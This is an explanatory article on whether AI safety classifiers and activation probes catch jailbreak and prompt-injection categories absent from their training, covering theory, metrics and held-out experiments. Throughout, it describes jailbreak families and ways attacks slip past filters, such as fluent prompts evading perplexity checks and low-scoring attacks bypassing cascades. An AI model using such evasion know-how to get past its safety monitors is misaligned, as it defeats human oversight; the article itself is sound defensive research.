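# Can safety classifiers flag attack categories they were never trained on?

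## Safety classifiers and what counts as an unseen attack

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, a response or a whole exchange with an AI system as safe or unsafe. Companies that run large language models put such classifiers around the main model because some people get past its own training with jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. A safety classifier released or sold as a ready-made filter is usually called a guardrail. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples of known attacks, and how often they catch kinds of attack that were absent from their training is an open question. That rate determines how much protection a filter gives between retrainings, because new kinds of attack keep appearing.

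Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers on the language model Claude Fable 5. When one of them detects a request for a restricted biology task, or a harmful output, the system hands the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. At launch the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones. Anthropic thought misuse could be catastrophic, so it accepted more false positives (flags on harmless content) to reduce false negatives (harmful requests that get through), even though this annoyed ordinary users. An update in August 2026 cut the hand-overs by about 85% in the company's tests.

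### Where a classifier sits

An input classifier can stop a request before the main model starts to answer. An output classifier checks the answer itself, so it may catch harmful content whatever trick produced it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system with one of each. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that some answers look innocent alone and are harmful only when read with the prompt. They replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer in the context of the prompt as the model writes it. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old pair, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is a bit under half the first, though two vulnerabilities are a small number from which to estimate a rate.

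Whether an attack counts as unseen also depends on whether the classifier checks the model's inputs or its outputs. Suppose an attacker disguises an old request in a new way, and the model answers in plain words. The disguised request is unlike anything in an input classifier's training data, but the answer is an ordinary harmful one, of a kind already in an output classifier's training data.

### The three common forms

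McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built all three common forms of safety classifier for a single task, identifying conversations that might lead to significant harm. For the fine-tuned text classifier, they replaced a language model's last layer, which turns internal numbers into a choice of next word, with a small layer that outputs a class, then trained the whole model on labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that a classifier trained this way never receives the written policy behind the labels. It has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common, and it can judge content the examples don't cover only by its resemblance to them.

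A language model used as a judge can classify attacks without labelled examples of them. The developer gives the model an instruction and the text, and uses its answer as the classification. McKenzie and colleagues gave the model two possible continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and one low-stakes, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, take a written policy along with the text and reason before deciding. A developer can therefore cover a new harm by adding a paragraph to the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that these models are slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better.

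An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). In its simplest form it is one weighted sum. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, define it for a text of n tokens as

f = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

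where x₁ to xₙ are the activations at one layer and w is a list of weights, the same for every token. Adding a constant b and squashing the result to lie between 0 and 1 gives the score, and the probe flags the text when the score exceeds a threshold. Training consists of finding w and b. Since the main model computes its activations anyway, the probe costs next to nothing: McKenzie and colleagues put the saving over a language-model monitor at about a millionfold. They paid for it in accuracy at strict settings. With 1% of low-stakes conversations raising a flag, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model baseline 55%.

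Live systems combine these forms. Cunningham and colleagues ran one such system on a month of real traffic. A probe scored every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a fine-tuned classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores then determined which of those to flag. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. In such a cascade, an exchange that the probe scores as clearly safe never reaches the stronger classifier, so the system can catch a new attack only if the probe gives it at least a middling score.

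### Three ways for an attack to be unseen

In this example, a harmless request stands in for a harmful one. The operator of a cookery assistant has forbidden all help with baking, and a user wants to know how to bake ginger biscuits.

The harm topic is what the attacker wants, such as malware or weapons advice in real cases. A request about biscuits has a new harm topic if the training data included forbidden questions about cakes and bread but none about biscuits. The user asks openly, as the people asking about cakes and bread did. The classifier catches the request only if it learned a category as broad as "baking" rather than just "cake or bread".

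Even if the training data includes plain questions about biscuits, a request about biscuits can still be an unseen attack if it uses a new attack technique, meaning a new way of disguising or delivering the request. For example, a user asks the assistant to summarise an email, and halfway down the email a stranger has written an instruction to explain how to bake ginger biscuits. This is a prompt injection, an instruction placed in material a model reads so that the model follows it instead of its user. Role-play and encoding are other techniques.

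Finally, suppose the training data also includes biscuit requests inside emails, but all from one collection of short English messages. The same technique then appears in a different collection, or forty pages into a long document. The topic and technique were both in the training data, so only the source or format is new.

A change in the source of the prompts can affect a detector's performance. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that a classifier trained to identify which of its datasets a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time. A detector can rely on the same signs of origin instead of on harmful content, which is why leave-one-dataset-out testing uses test data from a dataset wholly absent from training. A change of format can also cause errors. Kramár and colleagues found that existing kinds of probe, trained on short prompts, did badly on long ones, and they had to redesign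 the probe. They also tested on jailbreaks, a change of technique with no counterpart in the training data, and report that this problem remains partly unsolved.

To separate the effects of topic and technique, an experimenter has to hold one of them constant. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) does this by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one in nearly the same words. For instance, it pairs a question about printing passable banknotes at home with one about stage money. It then places both requests in the same wrapper, which is either one of 261 jailbreak templates and encodings or, for prompt injection, one of 65 emails, web pages and other documents. Because the wrapper is the same for both, a probe can't use it to predict the label and has to find the request inside.

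Their labels also show that definitions of an attack differ. This data labels a harmless request inside a jailbreak template as safe. But under the definition of prompt injection given above, a harmless instruction planted in an email is still an attack, because it displaces the user's own. Two classifiers with the same catch rate may therefore be detecting different things.

A classifier's failure to flag a new topic counts as a miss only if the policy covers that topic. Someone who knows only that cakes and bread are forbidden can't tell whether jam is forbidden too. In a separate post on Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic places fraud without a cyber element, game cheating and web scraping outside their scope. Other classifiers block some of these, and Anthropic does not regard some of them as harmful. If the cyber classifiers pass a fraud prompt with no cyber element, that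 doesn't show that they generalise poorly. Even a familiar topic does not settle the label. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) notes that most guard models are built on fixed category lists, and that a category such as violence or self-harm contains legitimate requests as well as harmful ones.

Researchers have to judge how different a technique must be to count as new. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks into broad families: hand-written prompts, strings refined by automatic search, prompts generated by another model, disguised requests, and conversations that move gradually towards the goal over several turns. A role-play prompt with a new character still belongs to an existing family. Researchers who count every new character as a new technique will probably get better results than those who withhold a whole family from training.

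An attack is normally called "unseen" if it is absent from the classifier's labelled examples. But a fine-tuned classifier starts from a language model trained on vast amounts of text, which may well include discussions of the attack. Under this definition, every attack is unseen for a judge with no labelled examples, which makes the definition too broad to be useful.

### Generalisation and rejection

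A system can catch the biscuit request in two different ways. The first is generalisation, where the classifier labels the request unsafe although its training data held nothing of the kind. The second is rejection, where a detector flags the request as unfamiliar without deciding whether it is harmful. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey centred on image recognition, gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should decline to label the photo rather than pick the likeliest dish.

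The table shows what each approach does with four inputs to the cookery assistant, supposing that biscuit requests in emails are new to it.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | "How do I boil an egg?" A good classifier passes it, and so does a rejection rule. | A plain request for a cake recipe. A good classifier flags it. A rejection rule passes it, because nothing about it is new. |
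| Unfamiliar | A letter in Welsh to translate. A classifier that generalises well passes it. A rejection rule flags it. | The biscuit request inside an email. A classifier that generalises well flags it, and so does a rejection rule. |

Rejection can catch attacks that nobody foresaw. Its difficulty is in the bottom row, where the rule gives the same answer in both cells. People send AI systems many strange but harmless things, so catching new attacks by their strangeness also causes false alarms. The top right cell shows why rejection can only work alongside an ordinary classifier.

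The input also has to be unusual in the property the detector measures. Some early guardrails flagged prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. Wang and colleagues observe that this works only against attacks that contain unreadable strings, so an attack written in fluent prose would pass.

Whether a classifier should generalise to a new attack or reject it as unfamiliar depends on how the developer has defined the labels. Yang and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs P(X) changes but the set of labels stays the same, from semantic shift, in which new classes appear and the distribution of labels P(Y) changes as well. Models are usually expected to generalise under covariate shift and reject under semantic shift. If the cookery classifier has the labels "safe" and "unsafe", the biscuit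 request belongs under an existing label and the classifier should generalise. If its labels are "cake", "bread" and "safe", the same request belongs to a new class and the classifier should reject it. Most safety classifiers ultimately make a binary decision, so a miss on a new attack counts as an error rather than as an input that no existing label fits.

Unfamiliarity also differs from uncertainty, because a classifier can be confident about an input unlike its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), another survey, separates out selective classification, which handles uncertain predictions on the kind of data the model trained on. Kramár and colleagues' cascade uses uncertainty, passing an input to a language model when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. A new attack may score well below both thresholds and so never reach the language model. Rejection methods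 use other signs of unfamiliarity, such as the energy score, which is computed from the classifier's raw outputs before they become probabilities.

### The fields that study rejection

Research on rejection goes on under several names, and usage is loose. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, remark that researchers use the terms interchangeably. Where authors do keep them apart, the differences are roughly these:

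- Open-set recognition trains a classifier on some of the possible classes, and the classifier must then sort those correctly while rejecting inputs from the rest.
- Novelty detection drops the sorting: it learns what ordinary data look like, often as a single class, and flags what departs from them.
- Anomaly detection differs from novelty detection in allowing for stray abnormal examples in the training data, and in counting surface changes, such as a scratch on a factory part, as well as new kinds of thing.
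- Out-of-distribution detection has much the same aim as open-set recognition but usually takes its unfamiliar inputs from a different dataset altogether.

Not everyone would accept this list. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) classes a zebra shown to a horse detector as an anomaly and a new breed of horse as a novelty, so the distinction depends on how far the input is from the normal class.

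In practice, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection differ mainly in how researchers build the test, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024). In a typical open-set benchmark, a detector trains on six of the ten handwritten digits and must flag the other four as unknown. In a typical out-of-distribution benchmark, it trains on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and must flag pictures from another collection, such as house numbers. A detector could do well on the house numbers simply because the two collections look different. Likewise, a safety classifier could do well by telling two benchmarks apart if the test draws its attacks from one and its harmless prompts from the other.

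### Reading the scores

Most classifiers and detectors output a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system flags an input. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Here are ten invented inputs to the cookery assistant, in order of score.

| Input | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
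| Cake recipe, plain request | attack | 0.97 |
| Bread recipe, plain request | attack | 0.91 |
| Cake recipe, through role-play | attack | 0.84 |
| "Who invented the croissant?" | harmless | 0.78 |
| Bread recipe, through role-play | attack | 0.66 |
| "How hot does an oven get?" | harmless | 0.52 |
| Letter in Welsh to translate | harmless | 0.41 |
| Biscuit recipe, inside an email (new technique) | attack | 0.30 |
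| "How do I boil an egg?" | harmless | 0.17 |
| "Will it rain tomorrow?" | harmless | 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.60, the system flags four of the five attacks (a true positive rate of 80%) and one of the five harmless inputs, the croissant question (a false positive rate of 20%). Raising the threshold to 0.80 removes the false positive, but the system then misses the second bread request. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the range of harmless or low-risk requests that it blocks on purpose, and it made that margin wider for Fable 5's cyber classifiers than for earlier models.

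AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five attacks and five harmless inputs make 25 pairs. The top three attacks outscore all five harmless inputs, the second bread request outscores four, and the biscuit email outscores two. The attack therefore scores higher in 5 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 21/25 = 0.84. Some authors instead report 1 − AUROC, which Wu and Wei call "probe error". Here it is 0.16.

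The false positive rate at 95% detection measures the share of harmless inputs a classifier flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of attacks. With only five attacks, 95% means all five, so the lowest-scoring attack alone determines the threshold, which has to drop to 0.30. Three of the five harmless inputs score above that, so the rate is 60%.

That attack is also the only unseen one. The AUROC is 19/20, or 0.95, on the four familiar attacks, but only 2/5, or 0.40, on the biscuit email, which is worse than guessing. A classifier can have a respectable pooled AUROC of 0.84 and still fail completely on new techniques, so results broken down by attack type are much more informative than averages.

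Fields also differ in which class they call positive. In the anomaly benchmarks that Yang and colleagues describe, normal inputs are the positives. Switching the positive class leaves AUROC unchanged if the scores are reversed too, but it changes the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate. That rate becomes the share of attacks the detector misses when it accepts at least 95% of harmless inputs. In the table above, the false positive rate would be 40% (two attacks in five) rather than 60%.

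A classifier with a high AUROC may still be of little use at the settings live systems need. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to refuse about 0.1% of real chatbot conversations. McKenzie and colleagues tested an attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most, and its mean AUROC was above 0.95 on their development data. But at 1% false positives on the test data, their best probe missed more than half of the cases.

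Evidence on unseen attacks comes from several kinds of work. Learning theory describes what can be guaranteed about a detector's performance on inputs from an unknown source. Some experiments withhold an attack type from training and then test on it. Others run released guardrails on newer attacks, or test confidence, energy and distance scores as criteria for rejecting inputs. Operators of live systems report results on real traffic, including false alarms. Studies of malware and intrusion detection train on older data and test on newer data. Other studies let the attacker see what the detector catches and try again.

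## What learning theory says about detecting the unknown

A classifier labels every possible input, including inputs far from anything in its training data. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, call the region far from the training data "open space". They worked on image recognition with support vector machines, which separate two classes by a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the training examples on either side. Each class gets half the space, and most of that half contains no data. In their illustration, a machine trained to tell dogs from frogs and birds labels a raccoon "dog", because the raccoon lies on the dogs' side of the boundary and nothing limits how far that side extends.

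They define open-space risk as a ratio:

R_O(f) = (volume of open space that f assigns to the class) / (total volume that f assigns to the class)

Both volumes lie inside a large ball that contains the training examples of the class. Suppose the cookery assistant's classifier places each prompt on a scale from 0 to 100. The harmless training prompts lie between 20 and 50 and the attacks between 60 and 70, so the boundary is midway, at 55. Open space is anything more than 5 points from the training examples of a class. The classifier labels everything from 55 to 100 "unsafe", and 75 to 100 is open space, so the risk for that label is 25/45, or 0.56. It labels 0 to 55 "safe", and 0 to 15 is open space, so the risk is 15/55, or 0.27. The open space labelled "safe" is more dangerous for a safety filter, because a new attack that lands at 10 gets through.

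The ratio depends on the size of the ball. If the scale ran to 1,000, the risk for "unsafe" would be 925/945, or 0.98, with the boundary in the same place. The ratio is therefore useful for comparing classifiers, but it doesn't estimate how often one will be wrong.

Scheirer and colleagues propose minimising R_O(f) + λ·R_E(f), where R_E is the error on the training data and λ balances the two terms. Their machine adds a second plane, so "dog" covers the slab between the planes instead of half the space. The cookery classifier could do the same by passing only prompts between 15 and 55, which would make it a rejection rule. Learning theorists study when enough training data would make such a rule reliable.

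### Learning from familiar data alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, set the problem out formally. All training examples come from a familiar distribution. At test time an input comes from the familiar distribution with probability 1 − α and from an unfamiliar one with probability α. A detector h has to classify the familiar inputs correctly and flag the rest. If every error counts equally, its risk is

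R(h) = (1 − α)·R_in(h) + α·R_out(h)

where R_in is the error rate on familiar inputs and R_out is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector fails to flag. With α at 10%, a detector that wrongly rejects 2% of familiar inputs and misses 30% of unfamiliar ones has a risk of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048.

The simplest way to apply the theory to safety is to treat harmless prompts as familiar and attacks as unfamiliar. A developer could also treat known attacks as familiar, so that the detector has to flag only new kinds of attack. Either way, the training data contain no examples of what the detector has to flag. The theory is about rejecting unfamiliar inputs and doesn't account for what a classifier can infer about new attacks from old ones.

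A domain is a pair of distributions, one familiar and one unfamiliar. The learner knows which domains are possible but not which one it faces. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if, as the training sample grows, a single algorithm's expected risk in every possible domain approaches the lowest that any available rule could reach there, even if that lowest risk is high.

They prove that learnability requires the following equation to hold for every α from 0 up to, but not including, 1:

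lowest R = (1 − α)·(lowest R_in) + α·(lowest R_out)

On the right side of the equation, the rule with the fewest errors on familiar inputs can differ from the rule with the fewest misses, whereas on the left a single rule has to handle both. The two sides are equal only if some rule is as good as possible, or nearly so, at both. The condition is necessary because the training data contain no information about α. The algorithm returns the same rule whether attacks make up 1% of traffic or half of it, and that rule has to be close to the best in either case.

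The condition fails if every domain is possible. The proof needs only one input that some available rule accepts and another rejects. For example, in one possible domain, harmless users and would-be bakers all send "How hot does an oven get?" and nothing else. A rule that accepts this sentence makes no errors on harmless users, and a rule that rejects it misses no bakers, so the right side of the equation is zero. But any single rule must either accept the sentence, at a risk of α, or reject it, at a risk of 1 − α. The left side is the smaller of these two risks, which is above zero whenever both groups are present. Fang and colleagues prove a matching result for AUROC, so using a measure without a threshold doesn't avoid the problem.

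*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the problem by letting the learner know α in advance. Overlap then no longer rules out learnability, because the learner can aim for the best compromise at that α, although that compromise still involves errors.

### Two worlds with the same training sample

Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is not learnable in general, even if no input is ever both harmless and an attack. Their argument compares worlds that can't be distinguished using the training data. Suppose every prompt again lies on a line, and the developer collects 1,000 harmless examples.

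| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | The same, except for a gap 0.00001 wide |
| Attacks | All at 2 | All at one point inside the gap |
| Chance that 1,000 harmless prompts drawn as in World A all miss the gap | 99% | The training sample is then the same as in World A |
| Detector that accepts the gap | Correct | Misses every attack |
| Detector that rejects the gap | False alarms on the harmless prompts there | Correct |

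A larger sample doesn't help, because a narrower gap has the same effect. Rejecting one tiny gap would cause almost no errors in World A. But the gap could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a detector that is safe in every version of World B has to reject nearly everything.

Suppose a detector's expected risk is at most λ in every world. In World B, accepting the attack point adds α to the risk, so the detector can accept that point with probability at most λ/α. The same holds for every point between 0 and 1, so in World A it accepts at most a share λ/α of the harmless prompts, and its risk is at least (1 − α)(1 − λ/α). Since this risk is also at most λ, λ ≥ α(1 − α). If attacks are 10% of traffic, no detector can guarantee a risk below 0.09, while accepting every prompt has a risk of 0.10.

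Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applies a two-world argument to detectors that recalibrate on live traffic without labels. In one world the habits of harmless users change, and odd but harmless inputs become more common. In the other, harmless users stay the same and attackers send inputs that look exactly like the odd ones. The two streams are identical, so the detector flags the same inputs in both. If it keeps its false positive rate at or below f when habits change, the share of these attacks it can catch is at most

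f / (α + f(1 − α))

With f at 10% and attacks at 5% of traffic, the ceiling is 69%. With f at 0.1% and attacks at 1% of traffic, it falls to about 9%. This ceiling applies to the attacks that are hardest to catch, which are those that look most like harmless oddities.

### Conditions that make detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri then ask which further assumptions would help, and they distinguish two strengths of guarantee. Under a uniform guarantee, the developer can calculate in advance how many training examples are enough for any domain. Under a non-uniform guarantee, the algorithm always finishes with a good detector, but the number of examples it needs depends on the domain and has no limit known in advance.

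The most useful assumption is that a gap of more than some known distance τ separates every attack from every harmless input. The detector can then draw a ball of radius τ around each harmless training example, accept whatever falls inside a ball and flag the rest. It never misses an attack, because no attack can fall inside a ball. It raises many false alarms at first, but these become rarer as more examples fill the harmless region with balls. Distance-based detectors rely on this reasoning. The guarantee is non-uniform because the harmless data might be scattered over any number of distant clusters, and the developer can't know how many remain undiscovered.

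If the harmless data also fit in a region of known diameter R, the guarantee becomes uniform. The proof cuts the region into cubes small enough that one training example covers the whole cube it falls in. In n dimensions, this takes fewer than M = (2√n·R/τ)ⁿ cubes, and (M/ε)·log(M/ε) examples are enough to keep the share of false alarms below ε.

In two dimensions, with R = 1 and τ = 0.1, M is 800, and about 155,000 examples are enough to keep the false alarm rate below 5% with 95% confidence. In ten dimensions M is about 10¹⁸, and a large language model's activations have thousands of dimensions. Real data usually fill only a small part of such a space, so a detector may work with far fewer examples than the proof requires, but the proof's guarantee would not cover it.

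Another natural assumption is that the harmless region is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two harmless inputs is also harmless. The detector can then accept everything between its training examples. This works in one dimension but can fail in two or more. In a simple example from Garov and Chaudhuri, nearly all harmless inputs lie on the rim of a circle and a few lie inside it. The region between any finite number of training examples is a polygon that touches the rim only at its corners, so the detector rejects almost all harmless inputs.

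The example depends on probability concentrated on an edge. If the harmless data have an ordinary density, which spreads probability over areas rather than edges, the method works with enough examples, though nobody can say in advance how many. A limit on how sharply the density can change also helps. If the density of attacks must fall smoothly to zero at the border of the harmless region, few attacks can lie very close to harmless inputs, which has much the same effect as a gap.

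| What the learner can assume | Can it learn to detect? | Is the sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No input is both harmless and an attack | Not in general | No |
| A gap of known width separates the two | Yes | Only if the harmless region has a known maximum size |
| No shared inputs, and one of the two densities changes smoothly at a known maximum rate | Yes | Only if the harmless region has a known maximum size |
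| No shared inputs, and the harmless region is convex | Not in general, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the harmless data have an ordinary density | Yes | Not in general, even in a region of known size |

Some guarantees assume much more about the data. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) derives a detection method whose guarantees, according to Garov and Chaudhuri, apply to Gaussian mixtures, which are data that form bell-shaped clusters. The method also beat a competitive baseline on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs.

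### No free lunch

Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, a standard result that no learning method does well on every problem. In the smallest case, there are three possible prompts, two harmless and one an attack, and the developer has seen one of the harmless ones. Nothing in the data shows which of the other two is the attack. A detector that accepts both misses every attack, so its risk is α. If the two harmless prompts are equally common, a detector that rejects both raises a false alarm on half of harmless traffic, so its risk is (1 − α)/2.

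The general proof uses 3N prompts, of which 2N are harmless, and a training sample of N. It shows that no detector can guarantee an expected risk below the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2, where α is the share of traffic that is attacks. When attacks are less than a third of traffic, this bound is α, the same risk as accepting every prompt. The theorem applies when the possible domains are so varied that, for sets of prompts of any size, every division into harmless and attack is possible.

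The argument above also limits the practical value of one of Fang and colleagues' positive results. They prove that, for detectors built from fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite, provided that harmless and unfamiliar inputs never coincide. Prompts of limited length are finite in number, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of ten tokens, and by that argument a sample of a third of them could still be too small. To learn from a smaller sample, a detector needs some basis for giving similar prompts similar labels.

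### The overlap limit

The results so far concern what a detector can learn from a limited sample. Another limit applies even to a developer who knows both distributions perfectly, and it depends on the total variation distance between them. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines this distance as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

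A detector flags some set of inputs. The probability of that set under the attack distribution is the true positive rate, and its probability under the harmless distribution is the false positive rate. By definition, the difference between them is at most the total variation distance d:

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ d

The miss rate is 1 minus the true positive rate, so

false positive rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − d

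Suppose d is 0.9, so the distributions are mostly separate, and the operator tolerates a false positive rate of 0.1%. Any classifier will then miss at least 1 − 0.9 − 0.001 = 9.9% of attacks, no matter how much training data it had.

The true minimum miss rate can be much higher, depending on which inputs overlap. Suppose a detector may flag at most 0.1% of harmless prompts. If a tenth of attacks and a tenth of harmless prompts are indistinguishable from each other, and everything else separates cleanly, the best detector misses exactly 9.9% of attacks. Now suppose instead that a tenth of harmless prompts are indistinguishable from attacks as a whole, as they might be if security researchers send the same requests as criminals. The distance is still 0.9, but the detector can flag only 1% of attacks without exceeding the 0.1% limit, so it misses 99%.

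Sadasivan and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), proved that total variation also limits the AUROC of any detector. They were writing about telling AI text from human text, but the proof works for any two distributions. In the form that *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives, the bound is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

At d = 0.9, this allows an AUROC of 0.995. In the example where a tenth of each group overlaps, the best detector reaches that AUROC but misses 9.9% of attacks at the operator's chosen setting.

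Reducing an input to a single score can make the overlap worse. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends a 2021 result by Zhang and colleagues about such scores. If a score gives the same value to many different inputs, some other distributions of inputs produce exactly the same distribution of scores. For example, attacks might be quite unlike harmless prompts but have the same distribution of perplexity, in which case a detector that uses only perplexity would do no better than chance.

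More information can reduce the overlap. A classifier that reads the answer as well as the prompt may separate two exchanges that begin with the same words. Seeing several requests from one account also helps. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that the distance between two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples from each grows. Suppose nine in ten of an attacker's requests are recognisable and the rest look exactly like harmless traffic. The chance that three independent requests all look harmless is 0.1%, so the distance rises from 0.9 to 0.999. But one person's requests are not independent, and an attacker may need only one answer.

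### Which conditions attacks meet

Fang and colleagues divide unfamiliar inputs into far and near. Far inputs differ from the training data in both meaning and style, and their theory shows that detecting these is learnable under suitable conditions. Near inputs resemble the training data in meaning or style and may overlap with it, and detecting these may not be learnable. The paper's examples are image datasets, so applying the distinction to attacks takes some judgement.

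An encoded request, such as one written as a long string of letters and digits, probably lies far from ordinary prompts, so the assumption of a gap is plausible in this case. But programmers also paste encoded data for harmless reasons, and the width of any gap depends on the features the detector uses. The guarantee also requires the developer to know that width beforehand. Rescaling the features doesn't help, because the proof depends on the ratio between the gap and the harmless region, and rescaling shrinks both together.

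It is harder to tell which case applies to an instruction planted in an email. If every such instruction counts as an attack under the policy, harmless emails and attacks don't overlap. But an attacker can add one sentence to a forty-page attachment, and in many representations the result will be almost the same as the original. This is close to the case where the two groups are disjoint but have no gap between them, for which there is no general guarantee.

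A politely worded dual-use request, which has both legitimate and harmful uses, may be word for word the same as a harmless one. The overlap limit then applies to any classifier that reads only the text. The amount of overlap depends partly on the policy. If the operator of the cookery assistant cares about intent, "How hot does an oven get?" belongs to both groups. If the operator forbids the question outright, everyone who asks it breaks the rule and the overlap disappears, but people who were only curious are refused too. Anthropic's safety margin for Fable 5 involves a similar tradeoff.

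Convexity seems the least likely of these conditions to hold. Whatever features the detector uses, a point halfway between a harmless question about chemistry and a harmless question about crowded places need not be harmless.

### Worst cases and real data

The impossibility theorems concern guarantees that must hold even when the domain is the worst possible one for the algorithm, such as one where an attack is hidden in a gap that the training data happened to miss. Garov and Chaudhuri note that benchmarks contain no adversary choosing the worst case, and they suggest that average-case performance may be better, which would help explain why detectors often work in practice. Attackers who choose their inputs bring the problem closer to the worst case, but they are limited by what they know and still have to make the attack work.

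The theorems also leave out much of the information a modern safety classifier has. Both papers exclude methods that train on examples of unfamiliar data (outlier exposure), which Fang and colleagues say perform much better. A safety classifier trains on thousands of known attacks and usually starts from a language model that has already learned a great deal about harmful subjects. If new attacks resemble old ones, that knowledge rules out many of the domains on which the proofs depend. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

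The overlap limit, by contrast, holds for every detector and every pair of distributions, but nobody knows the distance between the distributions in real traffic. Experiments can only put a lower bound on it, because a detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate can't exceed it. For instance, the best language-model baseline in the test by McKenzie and colleagues detected 55% of high-stakes conversations at 1% false positives, so the distance between high-stakes and low-stakes conversations in that test is at least 0.54. The 45% it missed may have been impossible to separate from low-stakes conversations at that false positive rate, or a better classifier might have caught them.

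## Experiments that hold attack types out of training

To find out whether new attacks resemble old ones closely enough for a classifier to catch them, researchers usually treat a known type of attack as if it were new. They sort their attacks into groups, train the classifier on all but one group, and measure how much of the missing group it catches. They repeat this for each group. Ordinary cross-validation also tests on examples absent from training, but it picks them at random, so every type of attack appears in both the training and the test data.

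*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) uses both designs on the same data. In the ordinary design, every attack method appears in both the training and test data in each of five rounds. In the hold-out design, each of seven rounds removes a whole family of attacks from the training data and from the worked examples in the prompts of language-model judges. Each round also removes the harmless sessions that came from the same machines as those attacks, so the detector trains on neither the attacks nor the harmless sessions used to test it. The paper treats the ordinary result as an upper bound and the hold-out result as the one relevant to deployment.

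The result also depends on how the researcher forms the groups. Suppose the cookery assistant's training data comes from three public collections of forbidden requests, and each collection contains plain requests, role-play and emails. If the researcher removes all the role-play, the classifier faces a new technique at test time, but it has still trained on the phrasing typical of each collection. If the researcher removes one collection instead, the classifier faces a new source, but the other two contain the same techniques. If the classifier reads a written policy, the researcher can also hold out a rule, such as a ban on jam, and supply it only at test time.

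### Holding out a technique or a topic

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to separate 1,483 jailbreaks from 13,735 ordinary prompts. With random training and test splits, the model caught an average of 98.3% of jailbreaks over 30 runs. They then held each of five jailbreak techniques out of training in turn.

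| Technique held out | What the prompt does | Examples labelled by hand | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior model | Tells the model to act as a more powerful one | 38 | 100% |
| Sudo mode | Invokes an administrator mode without restrictions | 22 | 100% |
| Character role-play | Asks the model to play a part | 112 | 96% |
| Simulated jailbreak | Asks the model to act as if jailbroken | 34 | 96% |
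| Ethical appeal | Gives moral reasons for breaking the rules | 10 | 92% |

Hawkins and colleagues attribute the differences to what was left in the training data. Superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreak are all types of privilege escalation, so when one is removed, the classifier still trains on the other two. Ethical appeal has no such related techniques, and they conclude that the more distinct a strategy is, the less likely the classifier is to detect it. This explanation is plausible but rests mostly on one rare technique. With 25 test prompts, for instance, just two misses would lower the catch rate to 92%.

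Apart from technique, the test prompts also had a lot in common with the training prompts. A single collection supplied 95% of the jailbreaks and all the ordinary prompts. The most common keywords in the jailbreaks were "ChatGPT", "AI" and "OpenAI", so a classifier could catch a sudo-mode prompt partly from these words. A much simpler method, which feeds weighted word counts to a set of decision trees, caught 95.7% of jailbreaks in the random splits. Hawkins and colleagues ran only BERT on the held-out techniques, so it isn't clear how well word counts alone would have done on them.

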